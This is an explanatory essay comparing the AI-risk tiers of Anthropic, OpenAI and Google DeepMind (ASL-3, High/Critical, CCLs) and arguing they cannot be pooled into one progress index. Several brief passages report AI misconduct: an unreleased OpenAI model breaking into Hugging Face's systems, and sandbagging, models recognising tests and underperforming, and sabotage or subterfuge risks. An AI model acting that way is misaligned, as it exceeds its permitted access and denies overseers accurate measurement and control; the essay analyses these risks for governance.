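# Combining ASL-3, High and Critical Capability Level designations into one index of AI progress

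## The three tier schemes and how a designation is made

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the world's most capable AI models, and each has a published policy on what to do as those models become dangerous. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Each company identifies a few capabilities that could lead to mass harm, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon. It then defines the level of capability at which the danger becomes serious and the precautions that apply at that level. A designation is a company's announcement that one of its models has reached such a level, or that it will treat the model as though it had.

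Between September and November 2026, OpenAI placed two models, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, in its Critical tier for cyber attack. Anthropic's best-known label is ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and Google DeepMind has its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A pooled index combines designations from several companies into a single number or timeline, which readers might take as a measure of how fast AI is advancing. The designations seem well suited to this because the announcements are public and dated, and come from people who can test the models before anyone else. Whether such an index is meaningful depends on what goes into a designation.

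### What the policies are for

All three policies are meant to determine when stronger safeguards are due. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same basic structure. Google identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk, tests for them, and plans mitigations in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that lists capability thresholds alongside the company's planned mitigations and its recommendations for the whole industry.

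The companies have clearly read each other's policies. OpenAI notes that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and Google cites the policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also cites the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which describes the common pattern in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to mitigations at each one, and is prepared to pause if the mitigations are not in place.

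Companies set these thresholds where they think a safeguard becomes necessary, without trying to space them at equal steps of capability. The thresholds can still indicate progress. When OpenAI reported in August 2026 that Astra might have reached Critical, it described its framework as "a guide for identifying progress in capability" and a basis for planning the company's response. That description seems fair for a single company. If the threshold and the standard of proof stay fixed, a model that crosses the threshold has probably got further in that domain than one that does not. This inference becomes less reliable if either of them changes, or if the count includes a second company's designations.

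### What kind of thing each label names

ASL-3 is a set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined the ASL Standards as technical and operational measures. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) divides ASL-3 into a Security Standard, which protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft, and a Deployment Standard, which guards against misuse. The Deployment Standard includes classifiers that screen prompts and answers, access controls for trusted users, and a search for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Until October 2024, Anthropic also used ASL numbers for models themselves, which is why many people still read them as capability grades.

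Under the 2026 policy, the ASL-3 label describes a model's protections and does not identify a single capability threshold. Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections at its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, which concerns known weapons. At the upper threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, it plans protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 over a wider set of uses. Anthropic also now bases its recommendations for the industry on arguments that make a strong case for safety, "rather than AI Safety Levels".

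High and Critical, by contrast, are capability thresholds. OpenAI uses High for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical applies to capabilities that pose a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. The step from High to Critical is therefore a change in the kind of threat, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same size in biology as in cyber attack.

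Google defines a CCL by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then determining the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. Google deems the risk below that minimum acceptable, because the model should lack the capabilities the scenario requires. "Minimal" is relative to the scenarios Google has chosen, so the word doesn't indicate whether a given CCL is above or below OpenAI's High. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover significant but less extreme risks at a lower level of capability.

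OpenAI and Google DeepMind use "Critical" and "Tracked" differently. "Critical" is OpenAI's top tier, but Google DeepMind uses it in the name of every level except the new Tracked ones, so a headline about a model at a "critical" level could describe two different findings. An OpenAI Tracked Category is a domain of risk, while a Google TCL is a level within one.

Matching levels by number is no safer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sorts risks into Tiers 1, 2 and 3. For cyber attack and biology, Tier 2 largely reuses the wording of High, and Tier 3 that of Critical. Matching ASL-3 to Tier 3 would therefore pair safeguards that Anthropic already requires for known weapons with OpenAI's threshold for novel weapons.

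### From threat model to announcement

A designation begins with a threat model, a causal story about how a capability could end in harm. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, out of reach with existing tools (for example, those of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company then defines a threshold. Roughly, a model meets the Critical threshold for cyber attack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance, or can plan and carry out novel attacks from a general instruction.

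The next step is testing, which is indirect because a company cannot let a model help start an epidemic to see whether it can. OpenAI uses evaluations that approximate the dangerous capability. It says some of them can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that doing well on them does not show that it has. To establish that, OpenAI looks to further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out the capability and more expensive evaluations by outside parties.

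Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds meant to flag when a model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment. An alert leads Google to examine how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response, but it is not a designation. If Google finds that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the response may include adjusting the alert threshold.

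After the tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) keeps both the group and the committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. None of the companies presents the decision as mechanical. OpenAI describes a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

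Safeguards are supposed to follow from the decision, but a company can apply them earlier. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had monitored all use of Astra with tools since 7 August, that it required its strictest security for Astra workloads, and that it had kept many of them paused. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold.

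Extra safeguards are not a reliable sign of a designation either. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, partly because it had become so difficult to rule out a crossing with confidence.

The last step is publication. OpenAI reports its findings in a system card, the document that accompanies a model and describes its tests. Anthropic also publishes system cards, and since February 2026 its policy has also required Risk Reports every three to six months that discuss whether it believes it has crossed each threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has separate entries for changes to the thresholds since the previous report. All of this still relies largely on self-reporting, a point that GovAI, a research organisation that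 studies AI governance, makes about Anthropic's new documents in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Companies also publish negative findings. In the first system card under the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any of the three Tracked Categories. A count of designations omits such results, even though finding that a model is below the threshold also provides information about its capability.

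### A model with five inputs

The process can be compressed into a simple rule. Suppose that a company has tested a model in one domain and holds some probability that the model's capability exceeds the written threshold. Suppose also that the company has a limit *a*, the highest such probability it will tolerate without making a designation. Then a designation appears when

P(capability > threshold | evidence) > *a*

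This rule is meant as an explanation. The companies describe judgements, and the rule is useful even if nobody computes the probability. It also simplifies by treating capability as a single quantity. Each of OpenAI's Critical thresholds can be met in either of two ways, so "exceeds" here means "falls anywhere within the region that the text describes".

The limit *a* represents the company's evidence rule, which is how sure it must be of a crossing before it designates a model. Suppose two companies test identical models against identical thresholds, and both put the probability of a crossing at 0.3. One designates whenever it cannot rule out a crossing, which we can represent as *a* = 0.1. The other requires a convincing demonstration, say *a* = 0.9. Only the first company would designate its model, so an index would record a gap in capability that does not exist. The first company's announcement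 would be a precautionary designation. OpenAI acknowledges that it has made such designations, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence of a crossing.

A designation depends on the domain, the policy version and the date, as well as the threshold and the evidence rule. The domain matters because a company can designate a model only in domains where it has written a threshold. Google has a CCL for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI decided in 2025 to handle persuasion outside its framework. The version matters because companies rewrite thresholds without renaming them.

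The date of a designation depends as much on the company's schedule as on the model's abilities. Google does its full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, OpenAI measures its Tracked Categories at each covered deployment, and Anthropic also has a cycle of periodic reports. A model inside the company may therefore have a capability for some time before any of these assessments or reports.

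An announcement that lacks these inputs is nearly useless for an index. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but did not identify the part. Without a threshold or a domain, an index could record only a second-hand date.

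### The versions in force

The table lists the latest version of each company's policy found by the end of November 2026 and the areas in which the policy sets thresholds.

| Policy | Latest version found | Areas with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
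| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, last updated 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, published 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment |

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. OpenAI's current text is much older than the others and may be replaced. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both reported a rewrite in August, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said only that it "will evolve" the framework, with outside organisations involved.

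No version 3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had turned up by the end of November, and the existing tiers were still in use that month. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported the designation on 5 November. The Frontier Governance Framework has not replaced the Preparedness Framework either, which OpenAI wrote "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it introduced the newer framework.

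### Ways of pooling

The crudest pooled index counts designations, adding one each time a company places a model at a tier in a domain. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, both at Critical for cyber attack, would add two. A company that releases many variants of one system will raise the total even if no variant is better than the last.

Counting first crossings removes that problem. A first crossing is the first time a company designates any of its models at a given tier in a given domain, so Astra counts and GPT-6 Cyber does not. However, this method limits how much each company can add to the index. OpenAI has three Tracked Categories with two thresholds each, so it can contribute at most six first crossings under its current framework, however capable its models become. The maximum also differs between policies, and a company can raise its own by editing its policy. Google did so when it introduced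 TCLs, with no change in any model.

Arranging all the designations, or only the first crossings, by date produces a timeline. People then read the gaps between events as the speed of progress and the order of the companies as a ranking.

Scoring on a common ladder means assigning points to tiers, for example one for ASL-3 protections, High or any CCL and two for Critical, and then adding the points or taking the highest. The point values at least make explicit which tiers are treated as equal. A plain count also treats a CCL and a High designation as equal, because each event adds one, but it leaves that assumption implicit.

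It seems reasonable to require that any of these indices change only when the models change, and that equal scores mean roughly equal capability in the domain concerned. An index that rises because a company has rewritten a threshold or relaxed its standard of proof is partly a measure of policy.

Most published comparisons are narrower. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the companies' policies by the commitments they contain, such as conditions for halting development and the timing of evaluations. It cautions that "each policy is unique". CNA's report on GPT-6 Cyber compares that model's Critical rating with the High rating of GPT-5.6 Cyber, but both models are from the same company and the ratings cover a single domain.

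OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a different measure that companies could share. This is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and would be used alongside other evaluations. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures over time to help establish "a shared measure of AI progress". The proposal concerns future standards and does not assess whether the existing tiers can be pooled. But a pooled index has to assume that companies apply comparable standards, and OpenAI also wrote there that it increasingly makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

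## Biological and chemical weapons thresholds compared

The three policies are most similar on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each set a threshold for models that help people with modest skills or resources cause mass harm with such weapons. Designations from different companies should therefore be easiest to combine in this domain, if they can be combined at all.

A biological or chemical weapons threshold has four parts: the people the model helps, the tools they would otherwise have used, what the help lets them do, and the harm that could follow. Two thresholds are interchangeable only if any model that crosses one also crosses the other, and a difference in any of the four parts can prevent that.

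### The lower thresholds

The table compares Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's High and Google's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift level 1. Google's level is a Critical Capability Level (CCL), and the last row is the TCL below it.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with | To do what | Severity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | Create or obtain, and deploy, non-novel chemical or biological weapons | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
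| High | "Novices": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats | No figure in the threshold; severe harm as OpenAI's framework defines it |
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Cause harm in Google's reference scenarios | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| CBRN TCL | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Cause harm in Google's reference scenarios | Material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm" |

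Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High thresholds describe almost the same person. Anthropic accepts a degree in any science, technology, engineering or mathematics subject as a basic technical background, while OpenAI requires the background to be relevant. A computer science graduate would count under CB-1 but perhaps not under High. This could make CB-1 slightly harder to reach, because a model has to do more for somebody who has never worked in a laboratory. Google sorts people by their resources instead. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes "low to medium resourced actors" to imply a similar level of expertise. That is a reasonable guess, but some novices are wealthy and some trained biologists have no money.

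The thresholds differ more in the tasks they cover. OpenAI's High threshold covers creating a known threat, while Anthropic's CB-1 also covers deploying it, so a model that helps with production but not with anything afterwards could meet High and miss CB-1. Google's CBRN uplift level 1 refers only to reference scenarios, which can involve radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI puts those weapons in a separate list of Research Categories, which have no High or Critical threshold, and Anthropic's two weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. An announcement that a Google model had reached level 1 might therefore not concern biology.

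In OpenAI's combined biological and chemical category, chemical capability has little influence on whether a model is designated High. The company plans safeguards against both kinds of weapon, but it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses those tests as the indicator for the whole category. A model that was excellent at chemistry but mediocre at biology could therefore stay below High.

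Severity is harder to compare because none of the lower thresholds contains a number. OpenAI's figure of thousands of deaths or grave injuries comes from its framework's general definition of severe harm. Anthropic explains "catastrophic risk" with examples such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, which would be far worse than thousands of deaths if they applied literally to CB-1. The company also declines to adopt any legal definition. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a much lower figure. Anterola and colleagues note that it covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

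The amount of help required is just as unclear. Anthropic uses the word "significantly" and OpenAI uses "meaningful". A post on AI Lab Watch, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Two testers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about the designation.

### The baselines for uplift

Uplift is a comparison between what people can do with the model and what they could do without it. In its simplest form,

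uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline tools)

The second term, the baseline, affects the answer as much as the first. OpenAI sets it at unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Google uses a baseline "without generative AI". Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for CB-2 but gives none for CB-1.

OpenAI's and Google's baselines would probably produce similar results for a model released in 2026, but the results could diverge later. OpenAI's baseline stays at 2021 until the company changes the text, whereas Google's seems to include any newer tool that is not generative AI, such as better laboratory equipment. As that equipment improves, the same model would show less uplift over Google's baseline than over OpenAI's.

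The missing baseline in CB-1 matters more. "Significantly help" could mean help beyond a textbook and a search engine, beyond the AI models of 2023, or beyond the AI models anybody can use today. Under the last reading, the first company to build a model with a given capability would designate it, but a rival that released an identical model a month later would not, because the help would already be available elsewhere.

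Anthropic probably intends its threshold to apply regardless of what competitors' models can do. It has committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if the availability of other models makes its own contribution small. Google considers other companies' models when deciding whether a deployment is acceptable. If a rival model with weaker safeguards is widely available, Google may be more willing to deploy its own, but this doesn't change whether Google's model has reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL).

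Researchers who run uplift experiments also have to choose a baseline. Anterola and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise by RAND, a research organisation, in which some teams planned an attack with help from a language model and others with only the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ in viability by a statistically significant amount. A control group with internet access is fairly close to the baselines that OpenAI and Google use. However, this design does not measure uplift over the AI models of 2023, so it would not settle a question about CB-2.

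### One model under three thresholds

A hypothetical model, M, shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose that everyone knows exactly what M does for people with a basic scientific training. Without AI, 5 in 100 of those who try to create a certain known weapon succeed. With M, 30 in 100 succeed. M gives no help with deployment, where 2 in 100 succeed whether they use it or not. The best rival models already on the market raise success at creation to 25 in 100. The chance of completing both steps is then:

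without AI: 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

with rival models: 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005

with M: 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006

Suppose also that the tools of 2021 are no better than having no AI, that one group makes an attempt each year, and that a successful attack kills 2,000 people.

M probably meets OpenAI's High threshold. With M, six times as many novices can create a known threat as with the tools of 2021, and the potential harm is on the scale the framework covers. The only doubt is whether 25 extra successes in every 100 attempts count as "meaningful" assistance.

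CB-1 is less clear because it includes deployment. M makes success at the whole task six times as likely as it is without AI, which seems significant, but this amounts to one extra success in every 200 attempts. Compared with the rival models, M makes success 1.2 times as likely. Whether M meets CB-1 therefore depends on the choice of measure and baseline, which the threshold doesn't specify.

For Google's threshold, we need expected harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate risk as the number of attempts per year, multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. For M, the additional expected harm is

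1 × (0.006 − 0.001) × 2,000 = 10 deaths per year

If "additional expected harm at severe scale" means that the expected total must itself be severe, M does not meet the CCL, because ten deaths is far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition. If it means any real increase in the chance of an attack that kills thousands, M could meet the CCL. On the first reading, M is High at OpenAI but below CBRN uplift level 1 at Google.

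If a successful attack would kill 100 people instead of 2,000, M might create a material risk of significant but not severe harm, which is what Google's TCL covers. It is unclear whether M would still reach High. That threshold mentions known threats without a minimum size, but OpenAI wrote the framework for harm to thousands. The TCL may therefore lie wholly below High, or overlap with a literal reading of it. An index that puts the TCL one step below High has to assume that they don't overlap.

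The mismatch can also go the other way. A model that gave no help with creating a weapon but a great deal with deploying one could raise the expected harm considered in Google's CCL without reaching High. These examples suggest that an index cannot apply a fixed correction, because High is not always a little easier to reach than Google's CCL.

### The upper thresholds

Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026 to match its threat model more closely. The threshold now applies to a model that can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic imagines a well-resourced team using the model to do the entire job, from design to deployment. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In its footnotes, Anthropic adds that the team might have millions of dollars and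 recent PhDs from top international programmes, and that the specialists might number in the hundreds.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the highest-risk class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The second is that, when connected to tools and equipment, it completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

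| | CB-2 | Critical, with an expert | Critical, without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | An expert | Nobody; the model acts alone |
| Compared with | The best AI models of 2023 | Not stated | Not stated |
| To do what | Design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon | Develop a novel threat | Complete the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat |
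| Severity of harm | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Potentially millions of deaths | Potentially millions of deaths |

The harms match better here than in the lower tier, since both companies have in mind something on the scale of a pandemic. The kinds of help the model provides match much less well. CB-2 covers a model that can replace a specialist, while OpenAI's first route to Critical covers one that gives an expert a new ability. A model might help world-leading specialists design something they could not have designed alone, but be too difficult for anyone else to use. It could meet Critical but would miss CB-2, because a team using it would still have to recruit a specialist.

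A model might bring a team of recent PhDs up to the level of specialists without teaching the specialists anything. That would match Anthropic's description of CB-2 almost exactly. Whether it would also meet OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on whether a recent PhD counts as an "expert", a term the threshold doesn't define.

OpenAI's second route to Critical adds to the difference between the two policies. A model would meet Critical if it could complete the synthesis of a known, regulated agent with no human involved, but it would not meet CB-2 unless it could also help a team produce something new. People often treat the upper tier as the one for novel weapons, which is correct for CB-2 but not for this route. The second route also barely needs a baseline for uplift, since the only question is whether the model can complete the cycle alone.

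Google has published a "CBRN uplift level 1" but no level 2, so a model that barely reaches level 1 could receive the same designation as one capable of replacing the world's leading specialists. The stronger model might not even reach level 1, because if it were useful only to teams with millions of dollars, Google could decide that it gave no uplift to actors with low to medium resources. Equating CB-2 with a very strong case of Google's CCL would therefore be a mistake.

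Anterola and colleagues also found the upper tier harder to align. They noted the gap at Google, and that OpenAI had not yet defined a test for Critical in any published evaluation. Their comparison uses the CB-2 wording from before the May rewrite, which covered significant help to threat actors such as expert-backed teams and was closer to OpenAI's first route. The new wording is clearer and more precise, but it matches Critical less naturally.

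### The lack of a shared test

Differences in wording would matter less if the companies all ran the same test, because readers could then compare scores instead of labels. Anterola and colleagues looked for such a test in biology and concluded that measurement is a bigger obstacle than wording.

The paper found that the three companies word their lower thresholds similarly, since all three describe help for people of limited expertise. It quoted slightly older versions of Anthropic's and Google's policies, but the lower thresholds read the same in the current ones. The thresholds share a general idea, but the case of M shows that this is not enough to make the designations interchangeable, and the paper calls the convergence "only textual". It also quotes Anthropic's admission, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, that "it is hard to be confident" about whether a model passes CB-1.

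A good shared test would need three properties. It should be unsaturated, meaning that the best models do not already score near the maximum. Researchers beyond a single company should have validated it. It should cover the whole process, from the first idea to a completed attack. No biological test that Anterola and colleagues examined has all three properties. The table summarises the main candidates.

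| Test | Room left for higher scores? | Used or validated across companies? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes: the best models score about 52%, experts about 22% | Yes, OpenAI and Anthropic use it | Practical laboratory knowledge |
| Long-form biological threat questions | No | Yes, according to the paper; OpenAI built them with Gryphon Scientific | Mostly planning |
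| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Little | Yes, according to the paper | Problems in laboratory protocols |
| TroubleshootingBench | Yes | Partly; only OpenAI uses it | Practical laboratory knowledge |
| Sequence-to-function modelling | Yes | Partly; only Anthropic uses it | One design skill |
| Expert uplift trials | Does not apply; these are experiments with people | Partly; only Anthropic runs them | Closest to the whole process |

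Coverage matters because an attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the chance of success is a product,

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each factor is the chance of passing one stage, given success at all the earlier ones. Suppose a model raises the first factor from 0.5 to 1. It has doubled the overall chance, but further improvement at that stage can add nothing. If another factor remains at 0.01, the overall chance cannot exceed 1%. Most existing tests concentrate on stages where the main barrier is information, which is where models already do well. The stages that depend on physical work or hands-on skill have no agreed test for AI assistance. A model's scores can therefore be impressive while its effect on the whole process remains small or unknown.

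Anterola and colleagues point out, however, that a stage may have several alternative routes, so a product based on only one of them underestimates the chance of success. They also expect automation to erode some of the physical barriers. A factor that is low today could therefore rise, and an index built on current test scores could miss when that starts.

Anthropic's expert uplift trials come closest to measuring the whole process, although they take place only in the laboratory. According to Anterola and colleagues, participants' scores for laboratory protocols were 1.82 times the baseline with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set its warning level in advance at 2 times the baseline. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, made more critical errors than Opus 4.5, and Anthropic judged it to be slightly less helpful.

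The rise towards a threshold and later fall in these results may not reflect real changes in capability. The trials were small and the published figures came without confidence intervals, so both movements could be noise. Recent models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, which might lead a model to underperform. Outsiders cannot replicate the trials, so there is no way to put an OpenAI or Google model on the same scale.

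Researchers can check predictions about cyber attacks against breach reports and simulated networks, but they cannot correct these biological estimates in the same way because the number of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era is effectively zero. Anterola and colleagues therefore rely on structured expert judgement for the missing figures, although the experts would also be estimating the success of attacks that nobody has carried out. Until somebody collects those judgements, Anterola and colleagues offer a common minimum threshold only as a target specification.

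## Cyber attack thresholds and the domains only some companies track

All three companies have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In most other domains, at least one company has no threshold and so cannot designate a model. The table shows the highest kind of entry in each company's policy for each domain: a threshold, a lower watch level, one of OpenAI's research categories, or nothing.

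| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Nothing | Research category | Threshold |
| Cyber attack | Nothing | Threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Manipulation or persuasion | Nothing | Nothing | Threshold |
| Misalignment | Threshold | Research category | Threshold, shared with AI research |

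No cell contains only a lower watch level. Google's TCLs are watch levels, and *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained in an April 2026 update that they would apply "in certain domains". But each of Google's areas also has a CCL, which is the higher entry.

Only two of the table's six rows have a threshold at every company. Google has a threshold in all six, while Anthropic and OpenAI have three each. Google's count is higher partly because the table separates domains that Google groups together. One set of Google's levels covers all four kinds of weapon, and another covers both AI research and misalignment. Even so, a Google model could receive a designation for cyber attack or manipulation that an Anthropic model with the same abilities could not.

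A gap in the table doesn't mean that the company considers the danger small. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones and prioritizes them in its research. It sets no threshold for either, partly because much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so it cannot fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers such as access to fissile material. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, had thresholds for all four kinds of weapon, but version 3.4 covers only chemical and biological ones.

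The misalignment row is the least uniform. OpenAI has several relevant research categories, including long-range autonomy and "sandbagging", which means performing differently in safety tests than under real conditions. These categories have no tiers, but OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category. Flynn and colleagues describe extra protocols that Google attaches to its thresholds for AI research, because it would probably use such capable models in its own AI development, where they might take actions that nobody directed.

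Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which depends on usage as well as capability. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic's table lists it under "Capability or usage threshold". Anthropic could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access and responsibility, and an index that counted the crossing would rise even though the model had not improved.

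### The cyber threshold texts

OpenAI and Google define their cyber thresholds differently. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to zero-day exploits, attacks that use a software flaw before its maker knows about it. The table gives Google's wording from September 2025.

| Threshold | What meets it | Compared with | Harm the company has in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Not stated | Many more attacks of existing kinds |
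| OpenAI Critical | Developing working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devising and executing novel attacks from a high-level goal | Not stated | Catastrophe caused by a single actor, for example through military or industrial systems |
| Google cyber CCL | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI | Severe harm, with no figure |
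| Anthropic | No threshold | Does not apply | Does not apply |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. To apply High, a tester could ask whether the model can break into a reasonably defended network by itself. The tester doesn't need to know how many criminals would use the model or how much money they would steal. Google's threshold describes additional expected harm, so applying it requires estimating how attackers would behave and what they would damage.

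Anterola and colleagues consider OpenAI's High threshold and Google's Critical Capability Level close enough to align, because both describe a large increase in attacks on defended targets. They found no equivalent to OpenAI's Critical threshold at Google or Anthropic. They add that a model could meet High without reaching Google's threshold, because the same ability can lead to different amounts of harm.

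A hypothetical model, N, shows how that could happen. Suppose that N can carry out a complete attack on a reasonably defended company without human help, so that it meets High. Before N, criminals made 1,000 serious attempts a year, 2% succeeded, and each success cost $50 million. With N, they make 4,000 attempts and 3% succeed. The expected harm per year is then:

before N: 1,000 × 0.02 × $50 million = $1 billion

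with N: 4,000 × 0.03 × $50 million = $6 billion

N adds $5 billion, which is well above the $1 billion in California's law and far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Google gives no figure, so N could be above or below its threshold.

Now suppose that companies also use N to find and repair their own weaknesses, and the success rate of attacks falls to 0.4%:

with N on both sides: 4,000 × 0.004 × $50 million = $0.8 billion

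Expected harm is now lower than before N existed. N can still carry out a complete attack, so it still has the ability that High describes. Whether it meets Google's CCL depends on whether Google subtracts the benefit to defenders, and the threshold's wording doesn't make this clear.

Real data would not easily settle such a case. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the global cost of cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. An extra $5 billion would be 1% of the central estimate, too small to detect given the uncertainty. A company applying Google's threshold therefore has to rely on a model of the harm, and two careful analysts with different assumptions could disagree about the designation.

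OpenAI's definition of High refers to "existing" bottlenecks without giving a date. As with the missing baseline in CB-1, this leaves it unclear whether identical models from rival companies would both qualify, although OpenAI probably means a comparison with older tools. "Reasonably hardened" is also a matter of judgement, since a target that was well defended in 2021 may not count as well defended after years of AI-assisted attacks.

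High is also open-ended. The word "including" in its definition suggests that automating operations and automating the discovery of flaws are examples of removing a bottleneck. A model can reach Critical, the tier in which OpenAI placed Astra, in just two ways, and neither is defined in terms of bottlenecks.

### Anthropic's missing threshold

In version 2.2, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed "significant investigation" and might need stronger safeguards. The category covered models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits. Anthropic set no threshold, and wrote that the right level and the required safeguards were not yet clear. It added that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary because defenders could use similar capabilities. It planned to consult experts,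 run specialised tests and work out a threshold for a later version.

No later version has one. Anterola and colleagues found that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category without resolving the question, although Anthropic continued to evaluate cyber capabilities. The four revisions since then have not restored it. Anthropic lists the changes in its policy's changelog:

- Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated research.
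- Version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board, more control over external reviews.
- Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel weapons.
- Version 3.4 revised the automated research threshold again and changed some rules for Risk Reports.

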